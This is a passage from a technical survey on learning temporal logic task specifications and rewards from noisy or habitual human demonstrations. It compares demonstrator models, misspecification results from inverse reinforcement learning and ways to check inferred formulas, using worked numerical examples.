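A single parameter often covers several kinds of error. In the model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, competence reflects bad luck, slips of the hand and distraction, so a value measured in one environment may not hold in another. For example, a demonstrator might have a competence of 0.95 on a calm grid. On a windy grid where each of ten moves has a 1/32 chance of a slip, and any slip ruins the run, competence would fall to about 0.69 even though the demonstrator is just as careful. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead model the wind in the transition probabilities and use the rationality coefficient only for the demonstrator's choices.

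The Boltzmann cost model expects waste but, unless someone adds a competence parameter, no failures.

Both maximum-entropy models assume that the learner observes every state correctly. STL robustness can tolerate small measurement errors, but failing to detect a brown tile is harder to handle because it changes a truth value from true to false.

In their standard forms, all five models treat each run as a separate attempt by someone who knows the rule, and none has a term for a habit or a misunderstanding.

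### Ten runs, three answers

The choice of likelihood can determine which formula the learner infers. Suppose the learner has ten runs and two candidate formulas, A and B. All ten runs satisfy A, which has one clause and is satisfied by chance at a rate of 0.25. Nine satisfy B, which adds a second clause to A and is satisfied by chance at a rate of 0.10.

The maximum-entropy likelihood, with competence estimated from the runs, scores B at 17.6 nats and A at 13.9. The flat likelihood with ε = 0.05 scores A 2.9 nats higher than B. For the clause-count likelihood, Shah and colleagues state that they intend one violation to cancel four satisfying runs. If the log penalty therefore equals four successes under a two-clause formula, or 8 ln 2, both formulas score 10 ln 2.

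All three likelihoods compare the extra credit that B earns for being stricter with the cost of its one violation:

| Likelihood | B's gain from nine runs (nats) | B's loss from the tenth run (nats) | B's lead over A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 7.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Flat | 0 | 2.9 | −2.9 |
| Clause count | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |

The flat likelihood does not reward strictness, so B can at best tie with A. The other two models reward B's strictness by similar amounts, but the clause count penalizes the violation much more heavily. B therefore needs a success rate above about 81 percent to beat A under maximum entropy and above 90 percent under the clause count.

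More data won't settle the disagreement if the proportions stay the same. With 100 runs, of which 90 satisfy B, maximum entropy favors B by 37 nats and the flat likelihood favors A by 29. The clause count still gives a tie, so the choice would depend on the prior. The prior of Shah and colleagues would make B four times as probable as A if the extra clause is an "always" or "eventually" clause.

Maximum entropy gives the right answer if the demonstrator was trying to satisfy B in the tenth run and failed, but the flat likelihood does if the task was A and B's extra clause is only a habit. The counts alone are not enough to determine which is the case.

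In the dinner-table example, the label on the tenth run could decide whether B stays ahead. If a judge who mislabels 1 percent of runs accepts all ten, B's maximum-entropy lead of 3.7 nats becomes a deficit of 0.9. If the judge accepts the first nine and rejects the tenth, the lead grows to 8.3. For a learner with these ten runs, asking the judge to label the tenth would be more useful than collecting many more unlabelled runs.

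### Correcting the recording

The tenth run may also have satisfied B and only appeared to violate it because of a faulty sensor. Fahim and colleagues designed their method for this case. It searches for a formula and a set of corrections together, allowing at most k wrong truth values per trace.

Suppose the robot crossed a blue tile, a brown tile and a yellow tile, but the sensor missed the brown one and recorded "blue, nothing, yellow". With four colours and three steps, the trace contains 12 truth values. If k is 1, the true trace could be any of 13 versions: the recorded one and the 12 that differ from it in one value. The drying rule holds in the version that restores the brown tile. It also holds in the version that removes the blue tile, because the robot then never enters the water. There are 79 versions with k = 2 and 794 with k = 4, so the search soon requires a lot of computation.

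A logic solver builds the formula and chooses which versions of each trace to use. Any version it uses must satisfy the formula if the trace is labelled good and violate the formula if the trace is labelled bad. A trace counts as misclassified if the solver cannot use any of its versions. Like Gaglione and colleagues' learner, the program looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the traces. This is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem, in which the solver minimises a numerical function of true-or-false variables.

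The definition, taken literally, gives the learner too much freedom. The one-word formula "brown" is true if a trace starts on a brown tile. With k = 1, the learner can correct the first step of every trace to make "brown" true for good traces and false for bad ones, so this formula fits any data perfectly. Users can make such formulas less likely by listing propositions that the formula must contain, as Fahim and colleagues did in their experiments.

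The corrections also carry no penalty up to k and are impossible beyond it, whereas a likelihood would penalize each one. If changing one value would make the tenth run satisfy B, the run could be explained by a real failure or by a sensor that misreads this value 1 percent of the time. If the original and corrected traces are equally probable under random actions, the maximum-entropy weights under B are 0.11 for a failure and 9 · 0.01 = 0.09 for a misreading, so the two explanations are about equally good. Allowing for both reduces the tenth run's penalty by about 0.6 nats, while a repair method with k = 1 would remove the penalty entirely.

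Fahim and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Gaglione and colleagues' learner, the original and one that also lets the user list required propositions. They generated traces from known formulas, corrupted them and gave the same traces to all three programs. Four tests used the air-conditioning rule. Fahim and colleagues' program reversed the rule in three of them, and in the fourth it took 73 seconds to return a complicated formula that barely resembles it.

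Six further tests used common LTL patterns with one or two propositions. The original learner usually returned a formula that was too simple, such as a single proposition. The repair method often came closer. For "whenever x₁ occurs, x₀ holds from then on", it inferred that x₀ holds whenever x₁ does. This rule applies at every step but doesn't require x₀ to keep holding after x₁ ends. The modified competing method kept that requirement but applied the rule only to the first step.

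These results do not show that the repairs help much, because the repair method and the modified rival returned equivalent formulas in four of the six pattern tests. In one of these, the repair method returned ¬x₀ U x₁ and the rival returned (x₀ → x₁) U x₁. These are equivalent because, before x₁ first occurs, x₀ → x₁ is true only when x₀ is false. The two programs also returned the same formula in one of the air-conditioning tests. Much of the improvement over the original learner therefore seems to come from telling the program which propositions matter.

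None of the three programs recovered the exact formula in any of the ten tests. The repair method was also slower, taking up to 73 seconds compared with 6 for the modified rival. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to develop a measure of how close an inferred formula is to the true one. Without one, their claim that the repair method's formulas are generally closer to the true ones rests partly on judgment.

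### Treating rare behaviour as unlikely

A learner can also avoid deciding whether an unusual run is a mistake by learning a probabilistic automaton, which is a DFA with a probability for each transition and a probability of stopping in each accepting state. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities along its path. If nine of ten demonstrations turn left and one turns right, the automaton can accept both and give the right turn a probability of 0.1.

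In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) build such automata from unlabelled demonstrations. Their program stores the demonstrations in a prefix tree and counts how many take each branch. It then merges states with similar continuations, adds up their counts and converts the totals into probabilities. A parameter α controls how readily it merges states.

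The first test used 1,000 simulated runs of an underwater robot that had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. The program recovered the correct structure, and its probabilities were within 0.02 of the true values. When the fish were moved into the robot's path, the robot visited them first, which was less preferred but still correct.

A second test used the five demonstrations from which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had inferred the drying rule. With α = 0.4, the program learned that the robot must recharge and, if it gets wet, must visit a drying tile first. This took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the earlier search. Although the program treats a habit that appears in only some runs as a preference, it can still learn a habit that appears in all of them as a rule. In this test, the automaton also required the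 robot to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because the robot had done so in every demonstration that included a drying tile.

With α = 4, the program merged too many states and kept only the requirement to recharge. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α is an open problem. To limit such errors, they let the user supply a safety formula. The program runs this formula's automaton alongside the prefix tree and merges two states only if the safety automaton is in the same state at both, so no merge can make an unsafe run acceptable.

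The alternative is to learn first, then delete the unsafe transitions and rescale the remaining probabilities. On the same five demonstrations, this produced an automaton with 13 states and an average probability error 22 times larger. Enforcing safety during learning produced a small automaton that kept the drying rule. However, the user had included that rule in the safety formula, so this result doesn't show that the program can infer it reliably from the demonstrations.

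The safety guarantee depends on the assumption that no demonstration violates the safety formula. Watanabe and colleagues also define a demonstration as a run that achieves the task. Their model therefore allows for unusual or inefficient runs, but not for failures. A demonstrator who accidentally touches lava breaks the assumption if the safety formula forbids lava. If the formula doesn't forbid it, the automaton accepts the accident as a rare way to do the task.

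The method handled inefficient demonstrations well in a test where a robot arm built an arch from three blocks. Of the nine demonstrations, five used the fewest actions, three took 1.4 times as many and one took three times as many. The program learned a four-state automaton, and the arm built the arch in the most preferred way. Chou and colleagues' cost bound would need a δ of at least 2 to allow the slowest demonstration, and would then eliminate few formulas. But counting works here only because most of the demonstrations were efficient. If the slowest method had been the most common, it would have become the most preferred.

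Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, avoid the merging step by using a more restrictive task model. Their program clusters frequently observed object positions to identify sub-goals, such as "the red block is in its place". Each automaton state is the set of sub-goals completed so far. If two demonstrations complete the same sub-goals in different orders, they reach the same state, so the robot can combine the start of one with the end of the other.

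The clustering partly protects against recording errors, because an isolated false position does not form a cluster. From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the program learned an automaton that allows six orders. When the robot couldn't find the yellow block, it changed its plan and continued with another.

Unfinished demonstrations are more dangerous. The program makes the last state of every demonstration an accepting state, and the robot follows the most probable transitions until it reaches an accepting state. Suppose eight people place four blocks in the same order and a ninth stops after the third. The state with three blocks in place then becomes accepting, and the robot stops there too, even though eight of the nine people placed the fourth block. A threshold on the stopping probability could prevent this, but Baert and colleagues' planner doesn't include one.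 Their method also has no safety formula to rule out a bad order that someone demonstrates.

In both methods, a sensible run that nobody demonstrated can have zero probability unless merging states or combining orders happens to cover it. A temporal logic formula such as "recharge and avoid lava" accepts such a run automatically.

### Formulas with a success rate

Another approach puts the tolerance for failure into the formula. In probabilistic LTL, P≥0.9[G ¬red] means the agent avoids lava with probability at least 0.9. The formula describes a policy rather than a single run, so a competent agent on slippery ground can satisfy it even if some runs fail.

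*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) learns these formulas from examples of good and bad policies. Each example is a Markov chain that gives the probability of every transition under one policy. The program tries LTL formulas in order of length and calculates the exact probability that each chain satisfies them. If every good chain's probability exceeds every bad chain's by more than 0.05, the program sets the threshold halfway between the lowest good probability and the highest bad one. If no single formula separates the groups, it tries combinations.

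The program was tested on an eight-by-eight frozen lake, where an agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In one test, ten good policies were meant to reach a campsite without falling into a hole, and ten bad ones were meant only to reach the campsite. In less than two seconds, the program found the formula P>0.76[G ¬hole]. This correctly describes the difference between the groups, but it omits the campsite because both groups were meant to reach it. A robot that used the formula as its task could satisfy it by avoiding holes, without ever reaching the campsite.

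The same problem appeared when good and poor policies pursued the same task, visiting campsite a and later campsite b. From ten policies, the program learned only that the agent should reach b with a probability above 0.97. From larger samples, it also learned that the agent should reach a with a probability above 0.94. Roy and colleagues correctly call the second formula more precise, but it still doesn't require the agent to visit a before b.

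The program requires complete Markov chains, so applying the method to demonstrations would mean estimating their probabilities from recorded runs. If nine of ten runs satisfy B, a 95 percent lower confidence limit on the demonstrator's success rate is only about 0.61. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 0.90 from one of 0.95 would take several hundred runs from each demonstrator.

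## How far do the inferences hold when the demonstrator model is wrong?

A wrong demonstrator model can still lead to the right formula. Quite different models lead to the same formula when the evidence is strong, but a minor modelling choice can determine which formula is inferred when two are nearly tied.

### A near tie that turns on competence

Suppose that only three runs in the five-run example satisfy the strict formula, and that the learner estimates competence separately for each formula. The loose formula (chance rate 0.4) then scores higher than the strict one (chance rate 0.1), with 4.58 nats against 3.75.

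This estimate gives each formula the competence that suits it best, 1 for the loose formula and 0.6 for the strict one. A learner could instead average over every competence p from 0 to 1, treating all values as equally likely:

- Strict: ∫₀¹ (p/0.1)³ · ((1 − p)/0.9)² dp = (1/60) / 0.00081 = 20.6
- Loose: ∫₀¹ (p/0.4)⁵ dp = (1/6) / 0.01024 = 16.3

The logarithms are 3.02 and 2.79, so the strict formula now has the better score. The loose formula scores well only if p is close to 1, and most of the values of p in the average are lower.

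If the learner also assumes that the demonstrator beats chance, each average starts at the formula's chance rate:

- Strict: (1/0.9) · ∫₀.₁¹ (p/0.1)³ · ((1 − p)/0.9)² dp = 22.8
- Loose: (1/0.6) · ∫₀.₄¹ (p/0.4)⁵ dp = 27.0

The logarithms are 3.13 and 3.30, and the loose formula again scores better. The cut-off removes more low values from the loose formula's average than from the strict formula's.

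The table adds two fixed competences and the case where four of the five runs satisfy the strict formula.

| Treatment of competence | Strict, 3 of 5 runs | Strict, 4 of 5 runs | Loose, 5 of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 3.75 | 6.81 | 4.58 |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 3.02 | 5.91 | 2.79 |
| Average from the chance rate to 1 | 3.13 | 6.02 | 3.30 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 3.64 | 6.69 | 2.80 |
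| Fixed at 0.9 | 2.20 | 6.59 | 4.05 |

With four successes, the strict formula is favored by at least 2.2 nats under all five treatments, but with three, which formula is favored depends on the treatment. In the second case, if a learner reports the result from only one treatment, its users can't see how weak the evidence is.

With more data, the learner can identify the right formula, unless it has fixed competence at a wrong value. Suppose 30 of 50 runs satisfy the strict formula and all 50 satisfy the loose one. Separate estimates of competence and both averages over it now favour the loose formula by at least 6 nats. Fixing competence at 0.7 instead favours the strict formula by 8.4 nats, ten times its lead after five runs.

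Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search method DISS with two ways of setting the demonstrator's reliability. They first fixed the rationality coefficient at 10, then chose it for each task so that competence came as close as possible to 4/5. The results were nearly identical, which is reassuring for their small grid, but comparing two settings on one task is a narrow test.

### Errors that people share

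Errors shared across demonstrations all support the same false rule, whereas independent errors vary and rarely do. Further demonstrations that repeat a shared error make it look more like part of the task.

Suppose the true formula has a chance rate of 0.1, and a quarter of the runs that satisfy it begin with a move north. A false formula also requires the run to begin with a move north, so its chance rate is 0.025. Let competence be 0.95 for both. By the size principle, a run that satisfies both formulas multiplies the odds in favour of the false one by 4. A run that satisfies the true formula but begins with a different move divides those odds by about 185.

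If each demonstrator picks a first move at random, the false formula soon becomes improbable, because one run with another first move cancels the evidence from almost four that begin north. If everyone begins north out of habit, ten runs favour the false formula by about a million to one, and twenty by about a trillion to one. The false formula gains on average whenever more than 79 percent of the runs begin north.

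As runs accumulate, the posterior generally concentrates on the formula whose predictions are closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to people's actual behaviour. A shared habit can make a false formula the closest. Recruiting more people helps only if their habits differ, so ten people with the same instructor may provide little more evidence about a habit than one person would.

Limited attention can produce a shared error too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers a simulated task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Someone focused on the cones may overlook the ice, and an observer who assumes unlimited attention could conclude that this person likes ice. For comparison, the paper lets inverse reinforcement learning add a bonus for visiting ice and a separate one for ice between cones. It points out that some sensible reward may always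 fit such behaviour well enough. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the observer's explanation is right.

Modeling the right kind of error helps, even if the model is rough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested reward inference on simulated people with known biases. Inference was much worse when the learner assumed Boltzmann noise instead of the true bias. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

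Allowing for a habit of beginning north limits the odds in favour of the false formula, as with the detour past the drying tile. If the learner assigns a 1 percent probability to everyone sharing the habit for reasons unrelated to the task, the odds stop at about 100 to 1. At 10 percent, they stop at 10 to 1. Getting this probability wrong by a factor of ten matters far less than leaving the habit out. But the limit applies only if the learner considers that habit, and if the 1 percent is split equally among a hundred possible habits, the limit for each is 10,000 to 1.

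### What mathematicians have proved about rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, a behavioural model is a function that turns a reward into a policy. Suppose the learner assumes the model f, but the demonstrator follows g. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to g if four conditions hold:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner infers a reward equivalent to the true one.
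- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards are also equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- The two models differ.

Two rewards can be equivalent in a weaker sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a stronger sense, if they rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error about how the demonstrator acts. It gives an action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards. It recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. To recover the full ranking of policies, the model must be correct in everything except the value of β.

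The optimality model, which assumes the demonstrator never errs, is not robust to any misspecification. The maximum causal entropy model falls between the optimality and Boltzmann models in robustness. It recovers the full ranking of policies if only its weight on entropy is wrong. If only the optimal policies need to be recovered, it also tolerates some other errors, but fewer than the Boltzmann model does. One reason is that a causal-entropy agent may prefer a worse action that leaves it more choices later.

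These results treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An assumed model f is ε-robust to the demonstrator's actual model g if the reward inferred with f is always within ε of the true one. A δ-perturbation of f is a different model whose policy for every reward is within δ of f's policy. They prove that f is ε-robust to all δ-perturbations that satisfy the third condition above if and only if rewards more than ε apart always give policies more than δ apart under f.

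No continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, passes this test for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The optimality model also fails for small ε in all but the most trivial worlds, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

The proof relies on extreme cases. If a reward R is multiplied by a tiny positive number, the agent behaves almost at random, and the same is true of −R, which ranks policies the opposite way. A very small change in behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred reward. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't prevent this, since most of that size can come from a part that has no effect on behaviour.

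Small errors in the discount can also have large effects. Suppose a learner raises the reward for entering a waypoint by 900 and lowers the reward for the next step by 1,000. With a discount of 0.90, the changes cancel. With 0.91, they reduce the value of the route by 10, which can change which route is best. Larger changes that cancel at 0.90 produce larger errors at 0.91, so any mistake in the discount, however small, can cause a large error. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the transition probabilities.

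Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude more hopefully that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that this result requires a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that two rewards can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure but rank policies in opposite orders.

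### Do the theorems apply to formulas?

If the state includes the memory of a formula's automaton, a formula is a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the definitions of robustness apply. But a finite list of formulas is much smaller than the set of all rewards, which removes some of the problems and creates a new one.

The theorem about small perturbations doesn't rule out reliable inference from a short list of formulas, because it assumes that the candidates include every reward of some fixed size, which no finite list does. If each formula on the list predicts a different policy, there is a smallest distance between any two of those policies. A learner that picks the formula whose predicted policy is nearest to the demonstrator's will be right as long as the demonstrator's policy is less than half that distance from the one the correct formula predicts.

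But the smallest distance may be tiny, because every formula predicts nearly random behaviour when the rationality coefficient λ is close to zero. Two formulas can also predict the same policy on one grid and different policies on another. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a task that forbids a hazard absent from the demonstrator's workspace, where the prohibition is impossible to learn.

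A wrong temperature can change which formula the learner infers, even though reward inference tolerates the same error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why rewards are less affected. If an expert is three times as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner can infer a reward three times as large, which ranks policies the same way. A formula's reward for success is fixed, so if λ is fixed too, the learner may have to choose a different formula to explain the behaviour, just as changing the fixed competence from 0.7 to 0.9 reversed the ranking in the five-run example. Fitting λ separately for each formula allows the scale to vary again.

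According to Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper, its positive results also hold for restricted sets of rewards. However, its definition of robustness requires the assumed demonstrator model f to be able to produce the demonstrator's actual policy, and a model limited to a short list of formulas and a fixed λ usually can't.

The counterexamples about transition probabilities use rewards with large terms that cancel on average. For instance, a reward of 1 for each intended move and −31 for each slip averages zero if slips have probability 1/32, but −1 if they have probability 1/16. All-or-nothing rewards rule out such terms, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that its negative results may not hold for restricted rewards. The discount is less of a concern because the formula likelihoods here use fixed-length runs without discounting.

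A wrong transition model can still lead the learner to mistake caution for a task requirement. Suppose a short route to a charger takes four moves beside lava, each with a 1/8 chance of slipping in, so a run succeeds with probability 0.59. A longer route through a drying tile always succeeds. With λ = 5 and the correct slip probability, the causal model gives the long route a probability of 0.89 if the task is "recharge and avoid lava", and 0.99 if the task also requires a visit to the drying tile. Ten runs along the long route then favour the extra requirement by only 3 to 1. If the learner's model omits slipping, both routes look equally good for the simpler task, and the same ten runs favour the extra requirement by about 960 to 1.

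### When half the actions are random

Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration*, tested how well a learner identifies a goal from poor behaviour. The agent cannot observe its state directly, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. For each goal, their planner computes a policy that balances reward against entropy, using the log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. They compared it with a planner that assumes optimal future choices and adds randomness only to the present action.

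One experiment used 1,000 generated runs in a grid with two possible goals, where the agent took a random action half the time. Two learners each saw the first five steps of a run, multiplied the probabilities of the observed actions under each goal, and picked the likelier goal. At low temperatures, the entropy-regularised learner had more true positives and fewer false positives than the other. At high temperatures, both learners did no better than guessing.

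The advantage was larger in a simulation where each learner saw ten steps of a pedestrian who either cared about being hit by a car or didn't. Delecki and colleagues explain that a careless pedestrian's best policy is always to walk forward, so the rival planner assigns a very low probability to a careless pedestrian hesitating. It would therefore label careless pedestrians who hesitate as careful. However, at six of the nine temperatures its true- and false-positive rates were both at the low end, which suggests that it rarely labelled anyone careful.

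This is good evidence that modelling future mistakes helps with random wrong actions, especially since the runs came from the kind of policy the rival assumes. But the learner chose between two goals, not among formulas, and the mistakes were independent. A demonstrator who always hesitated at the same place would be a harder test.

Delecki and colleagues also tested planning, rather than inference, in an environment that differed from training. In one problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. They trained the policies with hearing that was accurate 85 percent of the time. The entropy-regularised policy got up to 22.6 more reward than the rival policy when accuracy fell to 60 percent, but no more when it rose to 90 percent. These are the best results over 30 temperatures, so a user who had to choose one beforehand might gain less.

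Fahim and colleagues tested temporal logic inference on corrupted traces. In one test, the true rule was that x₀ never holds. Each trace had at most one wrong truth value, but an existing learner returned the opposite rule, that x₀ always holds. They didn't report results on unaltered traces, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the corruption.

Human demonstrators' mistakes are harder to handle. In the box-packing study by Cuellar and colleagues, one violation in a person's eight layouts was enough to exclude a rule, and the program recovered the hardest rule for 74 percent of participants. If independent slips were the only reason the program missed that rule, people would have followed it in about 96 percent of their layouts. But the study doesn't separate slips from failures to notice the rule, which would affect all eight of a person's layouts.

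Cuellar and colleagues tested one modelling choice by widening the range of candidate rules, and their program inferred exactly the same specifications from the human demonstrations. The result is therefore less likely to depend on their choice of candidates, although the rules concern positions in space, not events over time.

### Checking the model against the runs

One simple check is to remove a run and repeat the inference. In the five-run example with three successes and separate estimates of competence, removing one failure makes the strict formula win by 1.1 nats, while removing one success makes the loose formula win by 1.6. With four successes, the strict formula wins whichever run is removed. To detect personal habits, a learner should remove all of one person's runs at once. Shah and colleagues removed the failed missions from their air-combat data, but to test learning from successes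 alone, not to find which runs determined the formula.

Held-out likelihood is another check, which fits the model to some runs and measures the probability it gives to the others. If the learner leaves out each of the five runs in turn and averages over competence from 0 to 1, the loose formula predicts the left-out runs better by 0.83 nats. This is another near tie, and it contradicts the result of using the same average on all five runs at once.

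More seriously, held-out tests can favor a false rule. If everyone begins by moving north, the held-out runs begin that way too, and the false rule predicts them better. Testing on a new map or with a differently trained demonstrator is a stronger check. In work on temporal logic, Shah and colleagues used cross-validation on the air missions, and Li and colleagues used separate test runs. Both measured how well a formula predicted labels, which doesn't test a model of how people choose their actions.

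A posterior predictive test generates new runs from the inferred formula and demonstrator model, then compares them with the real ones. In the 50-run example, fixing competence at 0.7 led to the strict formula, which 20 of the runs violate. The maximum-entropy model treats each failure as a random run that violates the strict formula, and only a third of such runs avoid lava. The chance that all 20 would avoid it, as they did, is about three in ten billion, so the model is clearly wrong about the failures. With only two failures, the chance would be one in nine, and the test would provide little evidence against the model.

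Cuellar and colleagues collected ratings of layouts generated from the inferred rules, which provide a similar check with people as the judges. These layouts scored significantly above the middle of the scale, while layouts generated from rules that participants wrote themselves scored below it. The ratings test whether the rules look right to the demonstrator, but a person might not notice an unnecessary rule that repeats one of their habits.

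Tasks with a known rule can reveal habits more directly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used known rewards to estimate how noisy people's choices are or what they believe about the world. It proposes going further and learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. With temporal logic formulas, a teacher could ask people only to recharge. If they still begin by moving north, that move is probably a habit. The same runs would also give an estimate of their competence, although it may not apply to a harder task.

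Information beyond the demonstrations matters because behaviour alone can't always separate a person's aims from their mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that there are always degenerate solutions when a learner infers both from the same data and prefers the simplest combination.

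The learner can also ask people about a run on which plausible formulas disagree, as Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues did with a language model. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does this for users who know what they want but can't write it in temporal logic. In one example, a robot must deliver after each pickup, and the program asks about the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects it, which rules out the program's current formula.

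In the five-run example, the learner could ask the user about one of the runs that avoided lava but never recharged. If the user mislabels 1 percent of runs, the answer provides 4.6 nats of evidence, more than twice the largest lead in the table when three runs satisfy the strict formula. The learner could also test the habit of moving north by asking about a run that begins with a move south. That answer would help only if the user knows that the first move doesn't matter.
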